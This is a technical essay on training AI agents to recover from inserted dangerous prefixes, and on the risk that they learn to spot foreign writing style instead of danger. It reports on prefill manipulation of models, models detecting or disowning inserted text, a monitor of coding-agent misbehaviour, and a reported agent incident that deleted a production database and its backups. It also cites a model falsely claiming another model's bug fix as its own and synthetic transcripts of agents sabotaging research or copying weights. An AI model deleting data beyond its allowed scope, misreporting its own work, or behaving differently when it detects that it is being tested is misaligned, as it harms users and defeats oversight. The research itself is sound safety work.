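# Training Agents to Recover from Inserted Dangerous Prefixes: When the Agent Learns the Writing Style Instead of the Danger

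## Training recovery from a danger the agent did not create

Recovery training teaches an AI agent to stop and reverse a dangerous course of action that has already begun. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly writing reasoning, calling a tool such as a command line, and reading the result. Agents now hold credentials for servers, databases and email accounts, so a wrong step can do damage before anyone knows about it. Practising recovery is difficult because agents rarely get into serious trouble on their own during training. Trainers therefore often write the start of a dangerous course of action, insert it into the agent's record as though the agent had done it, and reward the agent for recovering. The inserted text usually differs from what the agent would have written, so the agent may learn to react to that difference instead of to the danger.

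The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) or action. A rollout is one complete run of the policy on a task, including its reasoning, actions and tool results. A prefix is the opening part of a rollout, from which the policy continues. To prefill is to place text in the model's own turn so that the model continues as if it had written that text itself. The inserted text is also called a prefill. Recovery means stopping or reversing a dangerous course of action already begun in the prefix.

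### What rare failures do to the training signal

In reinforcement learning the policy attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the update makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. A common method for language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts from the same starting point and compares them with one another. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

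A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes this problem for tasks so hard that no attempt succeeds. The arithmetic is the same when nothing goes wrong in any rollout.

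Suppose, for illustration, that the policy starts a destructive deletion once in 5,000 rollouts and the trainer samples groups of 16. The chance that a group contains such a rollout is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^16, or about 0.3%. If the policy recovers in one of every twenty such rollouts, a recovery occurs once in 100,000 rollouts. The other nineteen end in harm, and their low rewards lower the probability of everything the policy did in them. This may make the policy less likely to start a deletion, but those rollouts contain no example of stopping one.

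Now suppose all 16 rollouts start from a prefix in which the deletion is already under way. If two recover and earn 1 while the other fourteen continue the deletion and earn 0, the two get an advantage of about +2.6 each and the fourteen get about −0.4 each. The group then contains both recoveries and failures to recover from the same situation, which ordinary sampling would almost never have produced.

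In real use, serious misbehaviour can be rarer than one in several thousand runs. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a monitor reviewed tens of millions of OpenAI's internal coding-agent runs over about five months. It raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, fewer than one per ten thousand runs, and none at the highest level. Many of the alerts came from staff who were provoking the agents on purpose, and the count excludes any misbehaviour the monitor missed. Comparisons between models also need large samples. OpenAI used more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks when it reported that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

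Training can also fail to correct failures that are much more common than that. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a set of ordinary tool-use tasks in which an average of 12.4% of episodes contained a hidden hazard. After GRPO training, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 99.7% of the hazardous episodes, up from 91.6% before training, and the other two models they trained also became less safe. Acting without checking usually went well, so the average reward favoured it. Multiplying the penalties by four or eight did not teach the agents to check. Much of this is explained by GRPO dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Once the penalty is much larger than the other differences in reward, a single catastrophe in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about −√15, or −3.9, and increasing the penalty further has almost no effect on it.

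Dong and colleagues made hazards more common during training by drawing the hazardous version of a task with probability 0.4, then reweighted the results to match the real rate. A trainer can do this when the danger lies in the environment, but no environment setting will reliably produce a danger that consists of the agent's own half-finished action, so someone has to supply that action.

Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MiRL*, faced the same problem with agents that work in a command shell. Fresh rollouts can correct a particular misbehaviour only if the policy repeats it and the trainer catches it, which takes a great deal of computing because long shell sessions vary so much. They instead started rollouts from saved prefixes, each consisting of the instruction, the earlier steps and their outputs. The machine also has to be in the state the prefix describes, so they reran each prefix's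 commands in a fresh container and kept only the 219 of 640 prefixes whose outputs all matched. Their prefixes end just before the wrong step, so the training rewards avoiding it, whereas recovery training uses prefixes that include the wrong step.

Models may need practice at recovering from dangers they did not create. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the first 200 words of a small, unsafe model's reasoning on harmful requests and made four larger, related models continue from them. The four models' average safety score was 36.4% lower than when they reasoned without the inserted text. These were reasoning models answering questions without tools, but recovery training tries to break the same habit of continuing from a bad start in agents.

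### A deletion already under way

In an invented example that later sections return to, a company's server is running out of disk space, and an employee asks an agent to free some. In the trainer's prefix, the agent lists the storage volumes, picks the largest, remarks that it looks like an old test copy, and sends the command to delete it. The volume actually holds the production database, the live data that customers depend on. Erasing it takes several minutes, and the storage system accepts a cancel command during that time. The prefix ends after the delete command, and the policy takes over. The policy gets full reward if it cancels the deletion, checks what is left and tells the employee what happened, and no reward if it moves on to the next volume.

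The case is plausible. The AI Incident Database's entry *PocketOS* records that in April 2026 a coding agent reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and volume-level backups of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. The agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a testing copy, and used a broadly scoped access token to delete a storage volume. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. Recovery training can help only while something is still reversible, and nine seconds leaves time for one or two further steps at most, so the several minutes in the invented example are generous.

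Forced tokens are tokens that the trainer puts into the agent's turn and that the policy did not sample in this rollout. Tool results are not forced tokens, because they are not part of the agent's turn. Forced tokens can still be the policy's own writing. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which concerns unsafe reasoning, cuts the policy's own bad rollouts at the first unsafe point and replays the opening later. This opening is an own prefix, meaning one sampled from the policy in training. A foreign prefix comes from another model, a person or a program. Peng and colleagues used foreign prefixes for their counter-aligned prefills, which are inserted reasoning that leads towards the wrong response.

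Text is on-policy if the current policy sampled it in the context where it appears, and off-policy otherwise. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly looser test of whether the model could plausibly have produced the text from what came before. It counts a sentence as off-policy even when the same model wrote it in a different run. By either test, moving a model's own sentence to a new context can make it off-policy.

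### Two rules that earn the same reward

Suppose every dangerous episode in training opens with a foreign prefix, and every harmless episode is an ordinary rollout written entirely by the policy. In a harmless episode, the agent might find expired build files, delete them, and earn its reward by finishing the job. The trainer hopes the policy will learn to recover when there is danger, but the rule "recover when the text is foreign" also fits these episodes.

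| | Own prefix | Foreign prefix |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous:** the agent is deleting the production volume | *Empty in training.* Danger rule: cancels the deletion. Foreignness rule: lets it run. | *In training.* Both rules cancel the deletion. |
| **Harmless:** the agent is deleting expired build files | *In training.* Both rules finish the job. | *Empty in training.* Danger rule: finishes the job. Foreignness rule: halts and undoes useful work. |

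Write D = 1 when the prefix is dangerous and F = 1 when it is foreign. If D equals F in every training episode, the two rules prescribe the same responses and earn the same rewards, so no advantage computed from those rewards can favour either. In practice the upper left cell is only nearly empty, because the policy occasionally creates a danger itself. If a fraction ε of episodes breaks the pattern, and the wrong response in those episodes lowers the reward by c, the rules differ in expected reward by εc. With ε = 1/5,000 and c = 1, the difference is 0.0002. The trainer inserted prefixes because these episodes are rare, and the same rarity leaves little evidence to separate the rules.

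The upper left cell matters most after deployment, when only attackers insert prefixes and the dangerous beginnings are otherwise the agent's own. An agent that follows the foreignness rule could recover in every training episode and still let the deletion run the first time it makes the mistake itself. The lower right cell can also matter, for instance when an agent takes over a session that another model began.

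Intermediate rules also fit the training data, such as "recover when the text is both dangerous and foreign". An agent following this rule would leave harmless foreign text alone, so it would appear to behave sensibly in the lower right cell, but it would still fail to recover from its own mistakes. A test of the trained agent therefore has to fill both empty cells.

The policy learns to reverse course after foreign text because of the mix of episodes the trainer chose. Foreign text does not inherently call for recovery. In *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), the inserted openings come from correct solutions to hard problems, and the policy does well by building on them. Trainers usually apply a loss mask to leave the forced tokens out of the update, so the training does not directly teach the policy to write like the prefix.

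Whether a policy would learn the foreignness rule depends on which rule is easier to learn. An agent may need several inferences about names, mount points and recent activity to see that a volume holds live data, while signs of another author may appear in every line. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models already react to such signs. The models' next-token predictions were markedly more certain when they read their own earlier text than when they read another model's answer to the same question. The gap was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. The study used ordinary conversation without tools and did not reward the models for reacting to authorship, so it shows that the cue is available but not whether recovery training would teach a policy to use it. Asvin G. and Lindsey also warn that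 behaviour after a prefill differs from a model's natural behaviour, and that this complicates training with prefills.

### Style, likelihood and the kind of mistake

"Foreign" has so far covered several differences at once. A prefix from another source can differ from the policy's own prefixes in its surface style, the probability the policy assigns to it, and the kind of mistake it contains. Removing one difference can leave the others in place.

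Style covers wording, layout and habits such as explaining each command before running it. To isolate its effect, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, had other models reword a prefill while keeping its stance and arguments. They used low-stakes questions, such as indie games versus blockbusters, and asked each model afterwards whether someone had inserted part of its answer. Another model's wording raised the odds of disowning the text by a factor of 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Software can also leave such cues. In one of their tests on coding transcripts, the evaluation software had added hidden tags to some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the messages were not its own. Developers can address style cues by rewording the prefix as the policy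 would put it and cleaning up the formatting.

A prefix can match the policy's style exactly and still be text the policy would not have produced at that point. The usual measure of this is surprise, the negative log-probability that the policy gave a token before reading it. Asvin G. and Lindsey took a few opening words, such as "Haggis is", from a model's own answer to a question about haggis, and placed them after a request to discuss any food it liked. The model's later predictions were less certain than when the same words followed the question about haggis. In the disk example, a policy that nearly always inspects a volume before deleting it would assign a low probability to a prefix without that inspection, however familiar the phrasing. Trainers can measure surprise and discard the most surprising prefixes, or have the policy sample the prefix itself, but they can remove only the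 surprise that the danger itself does not account for. If the policy's own choices lead to a dangerous deletion once in 5,000 runs, the danger accounts for about 8.5 nats of surprise (the natural logarithm of 5,000), whoever wrote the text.

Rewording a prefix does not change the mistake in it, which may be one the policy in training would not make. A weaker model might delete a volume plainly labelled as production, while the policy would never do that but tends to assume that a backup exists without checking. Policies seem to have characteristic errors. When Tian and colleagues profiled the small model Qwen3.5-4B on shell tasks, eight types of error accounted for 52.1% of its wrong steps, and the most frequent was making false claims about tests.

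The content of the prefix may also affect whether a model turns back more than its style does. In the preference experiments of Wang and colleagues, all eight models were far more likely to abandon a prefill that argued against their usual choice than one that argued for it, with odds ratios from 6.5 to 32.4. Foreign wording had little consistent effect on turning back, even in the Claude models that were good at spotting it. This eases the concern about style somewhat, though these models had not gone through recovery training and the stakes were trivial. But a policy could learn to reverse any plan it would not have chosen. It would then appear to recover from every foreign error, yet its mistakes after deployment would come from plans it did choose, so it might not recover from them.

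The remedy is to collect the policy's own failures, but this reintroduces a likelihood problem, because stored failures can become less likely under the policy as it changes. *Self-ReSET* therefore limits how many prefixes it stores for replay and discards the oldest as new ones arrive.

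## Checking how foreign a prefix looks to the policy

A policy can learn the foreignness rule only if it processes its own text differently from other text. Trainers can check for this difference before training, and studies of existing chat models suggest that they will often find it. The recognition may be implicit, meaning the model's next-token probabilities shift when it reads foreign text. It may also be explicit, meaning the model answers correctly when asked whether it wrote the text. Implicit recognition is the greater concern for recovery training because the reward depends on what the policy does after the prefix, and the policy could come to rely on a shift in processing that it cannot report.

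### How models react to their own writing

Asvin G. and Lindsey measured implicit recognition through entropy, the uncertainty in a model's prediction of the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability the model assigns to v. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 when one token has probability 1, and about 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5.

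Five chat models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answered the same 20 questions, such as how to make a good cup of coffee. Each model then read all five sets of answers, placed in its assistant turn as if it had written them, and the entropy of its predictions was averaged over each set. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's prose were just more predictable, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The probability of all five matching their own answers by chance is about 1 in 3,000. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained as an assistant, showed no such gap when it read the same answers.

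The paper's abstract reports a larger difference, with entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text across model families and sizes. Authorship alone probably doesn't account for that much, because assistant formatting also lowers entropy, and entropy varies with the kind of text. Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages without chat formatting. When the researchers compared only chat models' answers to the same questions, the difference was largest at about 70 billion parameters, and even there it was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token. Still, a few tenths of a nat per token could add up to a fairly dependable cue over a prefix of several hundred tokens.

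The effect appears early in the training that turns a base model into an assistant. OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has public checkpoints from each stage. The base model showed essentially no gap between its own text and other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, the gap appeared in the assistant turn only. After direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, it also appeared in text placed in the user's turn or shown without chat formatting. Reinforcement learning then widened it modestly. Anyone starting recovery training from a finished chat model can therefore expect the cue to exist already in the assistant turn, where prefills go.

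These models are well behind the current frontier, and the questions were simple. An agent's transcript alternates between its own writing and long stretches of tool output, and Asvin G. and Lindsey do not know how the effect behaves in such transcripts.

### Surprise as an internal signal

The surprise of a token x is S = −log p(x). Entropy, H, is the average surprise over all the tokens the model might produce, weighted by their probabilities. A model sampling at temperature 1 draws tokens exactly according to these probabilities, so their surprise averages out to the entropy. The excess surprise, S − H, therefore averages zero on text the model has just sampled, although any single token can fall well above or below zero.

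Asvin G. and Lindsey tested how excess surprise affects the next prediction. They held a context fixed, appended one token chosen from twenty different ranks in the model's own predictions, and measured the new entropy H′. The results followed a roughly straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The slope a measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise, and β is the change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected. For example, suppose H is 1 nat, with invented values of a = 0.3 and β = −0.2. A token with a surprise of 1 nat has no excess, so entropy falls by 20% to 0.8 nats. A token with a surprise of 3 nats has an excess of 2, so entropy rises by 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 to 1.4 nats.

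In the experiment, the slope was similar for a chat model starting an answer, the same model reading web text, and a base model reading web text. The constant β was near zero on web text and strongly negative in chat, so in chat the model tends to become more certain with each token unless a token is surprising. A foreign prefix contains many surprising tokens, which would slow or reverse that trend. This could plausibly explain the cross-reading result, though the chat measurements come only from the first token of an answer.

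To test whether Llama uses information about surprise, or whether surprise merely correlates with entropy, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations at each level of surprise. They then pushed the activations towards those averages while keeping the text the same. Pushing towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. A similar push along the directions that encode entropy itself changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat, although the targets spanned 0.93 nats. Llama therefore has a usable internal signal of how unexpected the incoming text is, which already influences its next prediction. Reinforcement learning might need to do little more than connect that signal to a decision to stop.

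A prefix can surprise the policy by departing from its likely plan, even when the wording is familiar. When the chat model was asked to think of a food and discuss it, its choice was largely determined before it wrote its first word. Across 50 samples, it chose from far fewer foods than the base model did. This explains why the model's own words about haggis raised its entropy when they followed the open request. Entropy also rose in this way for all eight subjects tested. (One sentence in the body of the paper reports the opposite, but the abstract, discussion and plotted results all report an increase.) Similarly, an agent asked to free disk space may already be likely to inspect the volumes first, and a prefix that goes straight to deletion would depart from that plan.

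Explicit recognition works differently. In another experiment, Llama answered a question and then reported whether someone had written the beginning of its answer, after being told that the chance was 50%. When Llama had chosen a food itself, the researchers replaced its stored internal values for the user's question with those for a request to describe haggis, and it reported an insertion that had not happened. Similar replacements could cause false reports in all eight subjects. After a real insertion, the researchers replaced the stored values so that the question matched the inserted topic. In four of five subjects, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict then fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01.

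The replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The part of the change along the surprise and entropy directions had no effect on the verdict, while the rest reproduced the whole effect. Llama seems to compare its answer with the question only when asked for a verdict, through a mechanism separate from its running reaction to surprise. So if the policy answers "yes" to "did you write this?", a trainer learns little about whether its predictions react to the prefix.

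### Noticing an insertion and turning back from it

Wang and colleagues also distinguished detection from resistance. Detection means correctly identifying an insertion when asked. Resistance means that the continuation moves away from the position the inserted text was leading to, whether or not the model comments on the insertion. Recovery training rewards resistance, such as cancelling a deletion. If the prefixes look foreign to the agent, its resistance may come to depend on some form of detection, possibly implicit.

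For each of eight models, the researchers kept only the either-or questions that the model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted a prefill in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 words or so of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of the prefills that argued against its preference, depending on where they were inserted, and never disowned an unaltered answer. These rates are lower bounds, because the model had to reply immediately without reasoning. Under the most favourable questioning, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

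Detection and resistance often occurred separately. With a prefilled opening, Opus 4.5 identified the insertion but still followed it in 28% of trials, and resisted it without identifying it in 12%. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between the two measures was 0.08.

The rewording test described earlier shows what drives detection and what drives resistance. Each model wrote its own prefills, arguing either for or against its usual choice. Four other models then reworded them, without being given the question or any information about the model under test. A regression estimated the effects of wording, stance and placement on both outcomes.

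If Opus 4.5 disowned 10% of prefills in its own wording, the 4.7-fold increase in the odds of detection would mean it disowned about 34% of those in foreign wording. For resistance, the factor for foreign wording was about 1.07 in the researchers' preferred regression, with an interval that includes no effect. A simpler regression gave a factor of 1.6 for prefills that agreed with the model's preference, where there is little to resist, and implies a factor of about 1.04 for opposing prefills. By comparison, the factor for an opposing stance was 32.

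When the stakes were higher, Opus 4.5 resisted more prefills but was worse at detecting them. On questions about ethics and about attitudes such as power-seeking, it resisted 86.8% of opposing prefills in its reasoning, up from 48.7% on the trivial questions. Its balanced accuracy at detection, which averages the hit rate on inserted text and the correct-acceptance rate on untouched text, fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When it objected, it criticised the question or called the earlier text its own overthinking. This is encouraging for recovery training because the model already turned back from objectionable text that it treated as its own, though that text expressed opinions and did not carry out actions.

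### Inserted text in agent transcripts

Results from agents are harder to interpret because the transcripts contain many more possible cues. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts of an agent seriously misbehaving, for example by sabotaging research or copying a model's weights to an outside machine. They cut each transcript late in the misbehaviour, had a model write the next message, and then asked it whether it had written the earlier ones. Opus 4.5 said it had not in 88% of cases. The researchers had no comparable transcripts of Opus 4.5 misbehaving on its own, so they could not measure a false-positive rate. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model recognised the messages as foreign or would deny writing any serious misbehaviour, including its own.

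If models do treat misbehaviour as a sign that someone else wrote the text, an agent following the foreignness rule might also recover from its own flagrant misconduct, which would make the rule somewhat less harmful than it sounds. This would not help much with the disk deletion, because the agent begins it believing that the volume is an old test copy, and nothing in the transcript looks out of character until someone finds out what the volume contains.

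On harmless transcripts, where the researchers could compare a model's own runs with other models' runs, how well models recognized their own work depended heavily on the setting. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding runs but only 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on coding runs and 74% on chats. Most scores were close to chance when the question did not mention that text might have been inserted. Some models were also more likely to claim good work as their own than bad work. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a successful bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it claimed the fix and wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned nearly all the coding runs, including most of its own successful ones. A bias toward claiming successes is a particular problem here because dangerous prefixes nearly always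 depict failures, so a model may disown them for that reason alone.

The software that handles transcripts can add its own cues. The hidden tags mentioned earlier were originally message identifiers that OpenAI's servers assigned to GPT-5.2's replies. When the evaluation software reloaded saved transcripts and sent them to another provider, it appended each identifier to its message as a string of encoded characters. The tags were visible in the raw requests but not in the transcript viewer. Removing them cut Opus 4.5's attribution rate from 34% to 10% on chat transcripts but raised it slightly on coding transcripts, so the effect of such leftovers is hard to predict.

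Formatting also explains part of the detection on the preference questions. When Opus 4.5 explained why it disowned text inserted in its reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited an unusual structure, mainly a visible marker that opened a block of reasoning. The model rarely produces that marker for casual questions, so the difference was real, but a trainer could have removed it in minutes.

Models seldom mention insertions unless asked. In a further test, 14 models continued versions of 198 conversations, and in most versions the researchers had replaced an assistant turn. When asked how likely a turn was to have come from a different source, Claude Opus 4.6 scored replaced turns higher than original ones in about 80% of pairwise comparisons. When told only to continue, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. The conversations came from public datasets rather than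 the tested models, so the test measures how well models notice a change of author within a conversation more than how well they recognize their own writing.

The two studies suggest that the authorship cue is available before recovery training begins but has little influence on whether a model turns back. Recovery training that pairs foreign text with danger could increase that influence, though neither study tested this. The content of the prefix already makes models resist, which gives it an advantage over the authorship cue, but that advantage may disappear in cases like the disk deletion, where the danger is hard to see.

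Evidence on newer models mostly concerns standalone text. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon can tell almost perfectly from a single text which of the three biggest labs made the model that wrote it. How well they can name the exact model depends on how long it has been public. A new policy may therefore find a prefix from a widely used older model especially easy to identify.

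Whether models recognise their own writing is less clear. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked out their own text from a pair at least about 80% of the time on every dataset, but most models did little better than chance when they judged a single text. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reviews conflicting findings, including a study in which ten models rarely beat chance, and notes that trained classifiers identify the source of a text with high accuracy. Newer models are not consistently better at recovering from inserted prefixes, either. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports minor regressions in susceptibility to prefills compared with Sonnet 4.6.

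### An audit before training

Trainers can estimate how foreign the inserted prefixes look by comparing them with prefixes that the policy itself produced on the same tasks. Almost all of the policy's prefixes will come from harmless runs, because its dangerous runs are rare. This check requires only running the policy over each text and using a small classifier, without any reinforcement learning.

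Checking the raw tokens first makes sense because a formatting error would distort every later measurement. The trainer prints the exact sequence the policy receives for one of its own prefixes and for a foreign prefix, then compares the two token by token. Likely differences include hidden identifiers, missing reasoning blocks, the order of fields in a tool call, and spaces around the end of the prefix. A prefix that has been converted to plain text and back may also split into different tokens from those the policy would have sampled, even when the text looks identical. The usual transcript viewer is no help for this comparison, since it did not display the hidden tags.

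The trainer then computes the surprise S and entropy H at each token of the agent's turns, leaving out the tool results, and averages over the n tokens:

mean surprise = (1/n) Σ S

mean excess surprise = (1/n) Σ (S − H)

Mean surprise alone can mislead, because some passages are hard to predict whoever writes them. For example, a remark on what to do next could continue in many ways, but the end of a long file path is nearly fixed. Subtracting the entropy corrects for this. The policy should compute both quantities with the full context, including the user's request and the tool results. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) shows how much context matters. It used perplexity, the exponential of mean surprise, to separate four small models' news summaries from human ones. With the article in view, perplexity ranked a human summary as more surprising than the model's own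 in 97% to 99.7% of pairs. Without the article, the figure dropped to between 32% and 52%, which is no better than guessing and in one case well below it.

Text can have low surprise even if the policy did not write it. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026), Llama 3.1 70B had very low entropy on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, yet correctly identified them as text it had not written. Foreign text can even have negative excess surprise, meaning its surprise is lower than the policy's entropy. If the policy splits its probability 60/40 between two tokens, its entropy is 0.67 nats, but the likelier token has a surprise of only 0.51. A writer that always chooses the likelier token therefore has an excess of −0.16 nats per token, or about −32 nats over 200 such tokens. The policy's own text will also have negative excess surprise if the trainer samples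 it at a temperature below 1. The right comparison is therefore with the policy's own prefixes under the same sampling settings, and a foreign prefix can differ from them by being either too predictable or too surprising.

The numbers in this disk deletion example are invented. A weaker model wrote the dangerous prefix, and the agent's part of it has 200 tokens. The policy's own prefixes on similar tasks average 0.42 nats of surprise and 0.41 nats of entropy per token, so their mean excess of surprise over entropy is 0.01 nats per token.

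| Part of the prefix | Tokens | Total surprise | Total entropy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in sentences | 150 | 165 | 105 | 60 |
| Headings and layout | 30 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| The delete command | 8 | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| Everything else | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| **Whole prefix** | **200** | **225** | **125** | **100** |

The mean surprise is 225/200, or about 1.1 nats, and the mean excess is 100/200, or 0.5 nats. If the policy begins such a deletion once in 5,000 runs, the rarity of the danger accounts for roughly 8.5 of the 100 nats. Most of the rest comes from the other model's prose and layout, which the trainer can change without altering the danger. The delete command's surprise of 13 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 440,000 at that point in the transcript, much lower than the policy's overall rate of dangerous deletions. The policy may rarely make this particular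 mistake, and rewording the prefix would not fix that. This problem would be hard to see in the mean excess, because the command adds only 0.06 nats per token to it.

Surprise gives only one number per token, and some differences between own and foreign text cancel out when those numbers are averaged. A classifier trained to separate own from foreign prefixes can pick up some of these differences. Ardoin and colleagues averaged each model's internal activations over a text and trained a simple linear classifier on the averages. It separated the model's own summaries from human ones almost perfectly, with or without the article, in models as small as 1 billion parameters. This is a reason not to trust the near-zero entropy gap in small models, although two chat models usually write more alike than a model and a journalist do. For the audit, a classifier trained only on the text would find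 cues such as favourite phrases, while one trained on the policy's activations would find cues that the policy has already computed and could most easily learn to use.

If all the foreign training examples are dangerous and all the policy's own examples are harmless, the classifier can score perfectly by recognising danger, and the trainer will learn nothing about style. The foreign source should therefore also write harmless prefixes for the same tasks, with similar lengths and success rates. The trainer fits the classifier on harmless text from both sources, holds out some tasks for testing, and then applies the classifier to the dangerous prefixes. The aim is a score near chance on the held-out tasks. If the score is high, the trainer can look for the reason among the tokens with the most excess surprise. One way to lower the score is to have the prefix's writer imitate samples of the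 policy's own work.

None of these studies establishes a safe threshold for surprise or classifier accuracy, so the audit works better for choosing between sources of prefixes than for approving one. A high classifier score shows that a cue exists, but the policy may not use it. A score at chance doesn't rule out a cue, because reinforcement learning may find one that a linear classifier trained on a few thousand examples missed. Testing the trained agent is therefore still necessary.

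## When recovery works on inserted errors but not on the model's own

The clearest evidence that a model can learn to recover from inserted errors but not from its own comes from experiments with arithmetic and Sudoku, not agents. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to correct errors that a program had inserted into their working. The models caught most of these errors, but in nearly every setting they missed many more of the errors that similar models make naturally.

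### Practising on injected errors

The method comes from self-driving cars. A model that has only imitated good driving has never practised returning to the middle of the lane, so its small errors accumulate. In one project that Wu and colleagues describe, the car drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. The engineers solved this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the model to steer back. Wu and colleagues tried the equivalent for written reasoning.

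The experiments used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Math, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2) and two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. For each task, one version of each model was fine-tuned only on correct worked solutions, and another on a mix of 80% correct solutions and 20% with one to four errors injected at random steps. Each injection put a wrong step and the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" before the correct step. A loss mask kept the wrong step out of the update.

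In one of their examples, the model adds 9,872 and 86,380, whose sum is 96,252. The leftmost column adds up to 9, but the injector changed this to 10, as if the model had carried one too many, and the result became 106,252. Half of the errors injected into additions were such carry errors, and the rest changed a digit or two or added a small random number. In Sudoku, half of the injected errors were illegal moves. The other half filled a cell that still had more than one possible number, although the training solutions only filled cells with one possibility left.

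To test the models, Wu and colleagues cut a solution off just after its first error and had the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the next step was the announcement, and as corrected if the step after that was right. Some of the test errors came from the injector and others from the version trained on clean solutions. The paper calls the second group "on-policy", but the model that wrote them was trained slightly differently from the model under test, though both started from the same base model.

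On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the injected errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognised 83% and 20%. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5 on multiplication, which recognised 100% of the injected errors and 78% of the natural ones. But its correction rate fell from 99% to 40%, so it fixed only about half of the natural errors it recognised. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original wrong step a quarter of the time.

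The training also did little for overall accuracy. Compared with clean training, it added less than five percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it added about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and none for gemma-3. On multiplication, sampling at higher temperatures did not close the gap, and giving the correction steps more weight in training did not help Qwen2.5.

### Why the wording cannot explain the gap

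The injector might have produced errors unlike the ones the models make themselves. To check this, Wu and colleagues took 100 multiplication solutions in which each clean-trained model had made an error. They cut each solution off just before the first wrong step and had the injector write 10,000 wrong steps there. At least one of the 10,000 matched the model's own error token for token in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama-3.2 and 99.0% for gemma-3.

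One match in 10,000 tries is a lenient standard, since an error that the injector produces once in 3,000 tries would pass about 96% of the time. The researchers also measured how often the injector produced each natural error. It gave the exact natural error a probability above 15% in about 70% of Qwen2.5's solutions but only about 30% of gemma-3's. Qwen2.5 also kept most of its recognition on multiplication, so a mismatch in the frequency of errors may account for part of gemma-3's decline.

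The wording is a much less likely cause. In multiplication the steps follow a fixed template, and every step before the first error is correct whether the injector or the sibling produced the error. If both write the same wrong number on the same problem, the two prefixes are identical, and the model must treat them identically because its response depends only on the text it reads. The gap therefore has to come from where the errors fall. The injector chose steps at random, including many that the model could do correctly. Natural errors fall on steps that the sibling got wrong, many of which are probably difficult for the model under test too.

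The models may have learned to compare each step with what they would have written themselves, and to announce a mistake when the two differed. This is inferred from the results, and Wu and colleagues did not test it. The table applies this rule to the injected error above and to a made-up example of a natural error, in which the model adds 4,618 and 53,290.

| | Step in the prefix | What the model would write | Correct answer | Comparison rule | Reliable check |
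|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Injected error** | 106,252 | 96,252 | 96,252 | Announces a mistake | Announces a mistake |
| **Natural error** | 58,008 | 58,008 | 57,908 | Carries on | Announces a mistake |

The comparison rule would have done well in training because an injected error, unlike a natural one, usually contradicts what the model was about to write and so has high surprise. The rule would also explain why Qwen2.5 sometimes wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated the wrong number, since that number was still its best answer. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that the model still gives the wrong step the highest probability.

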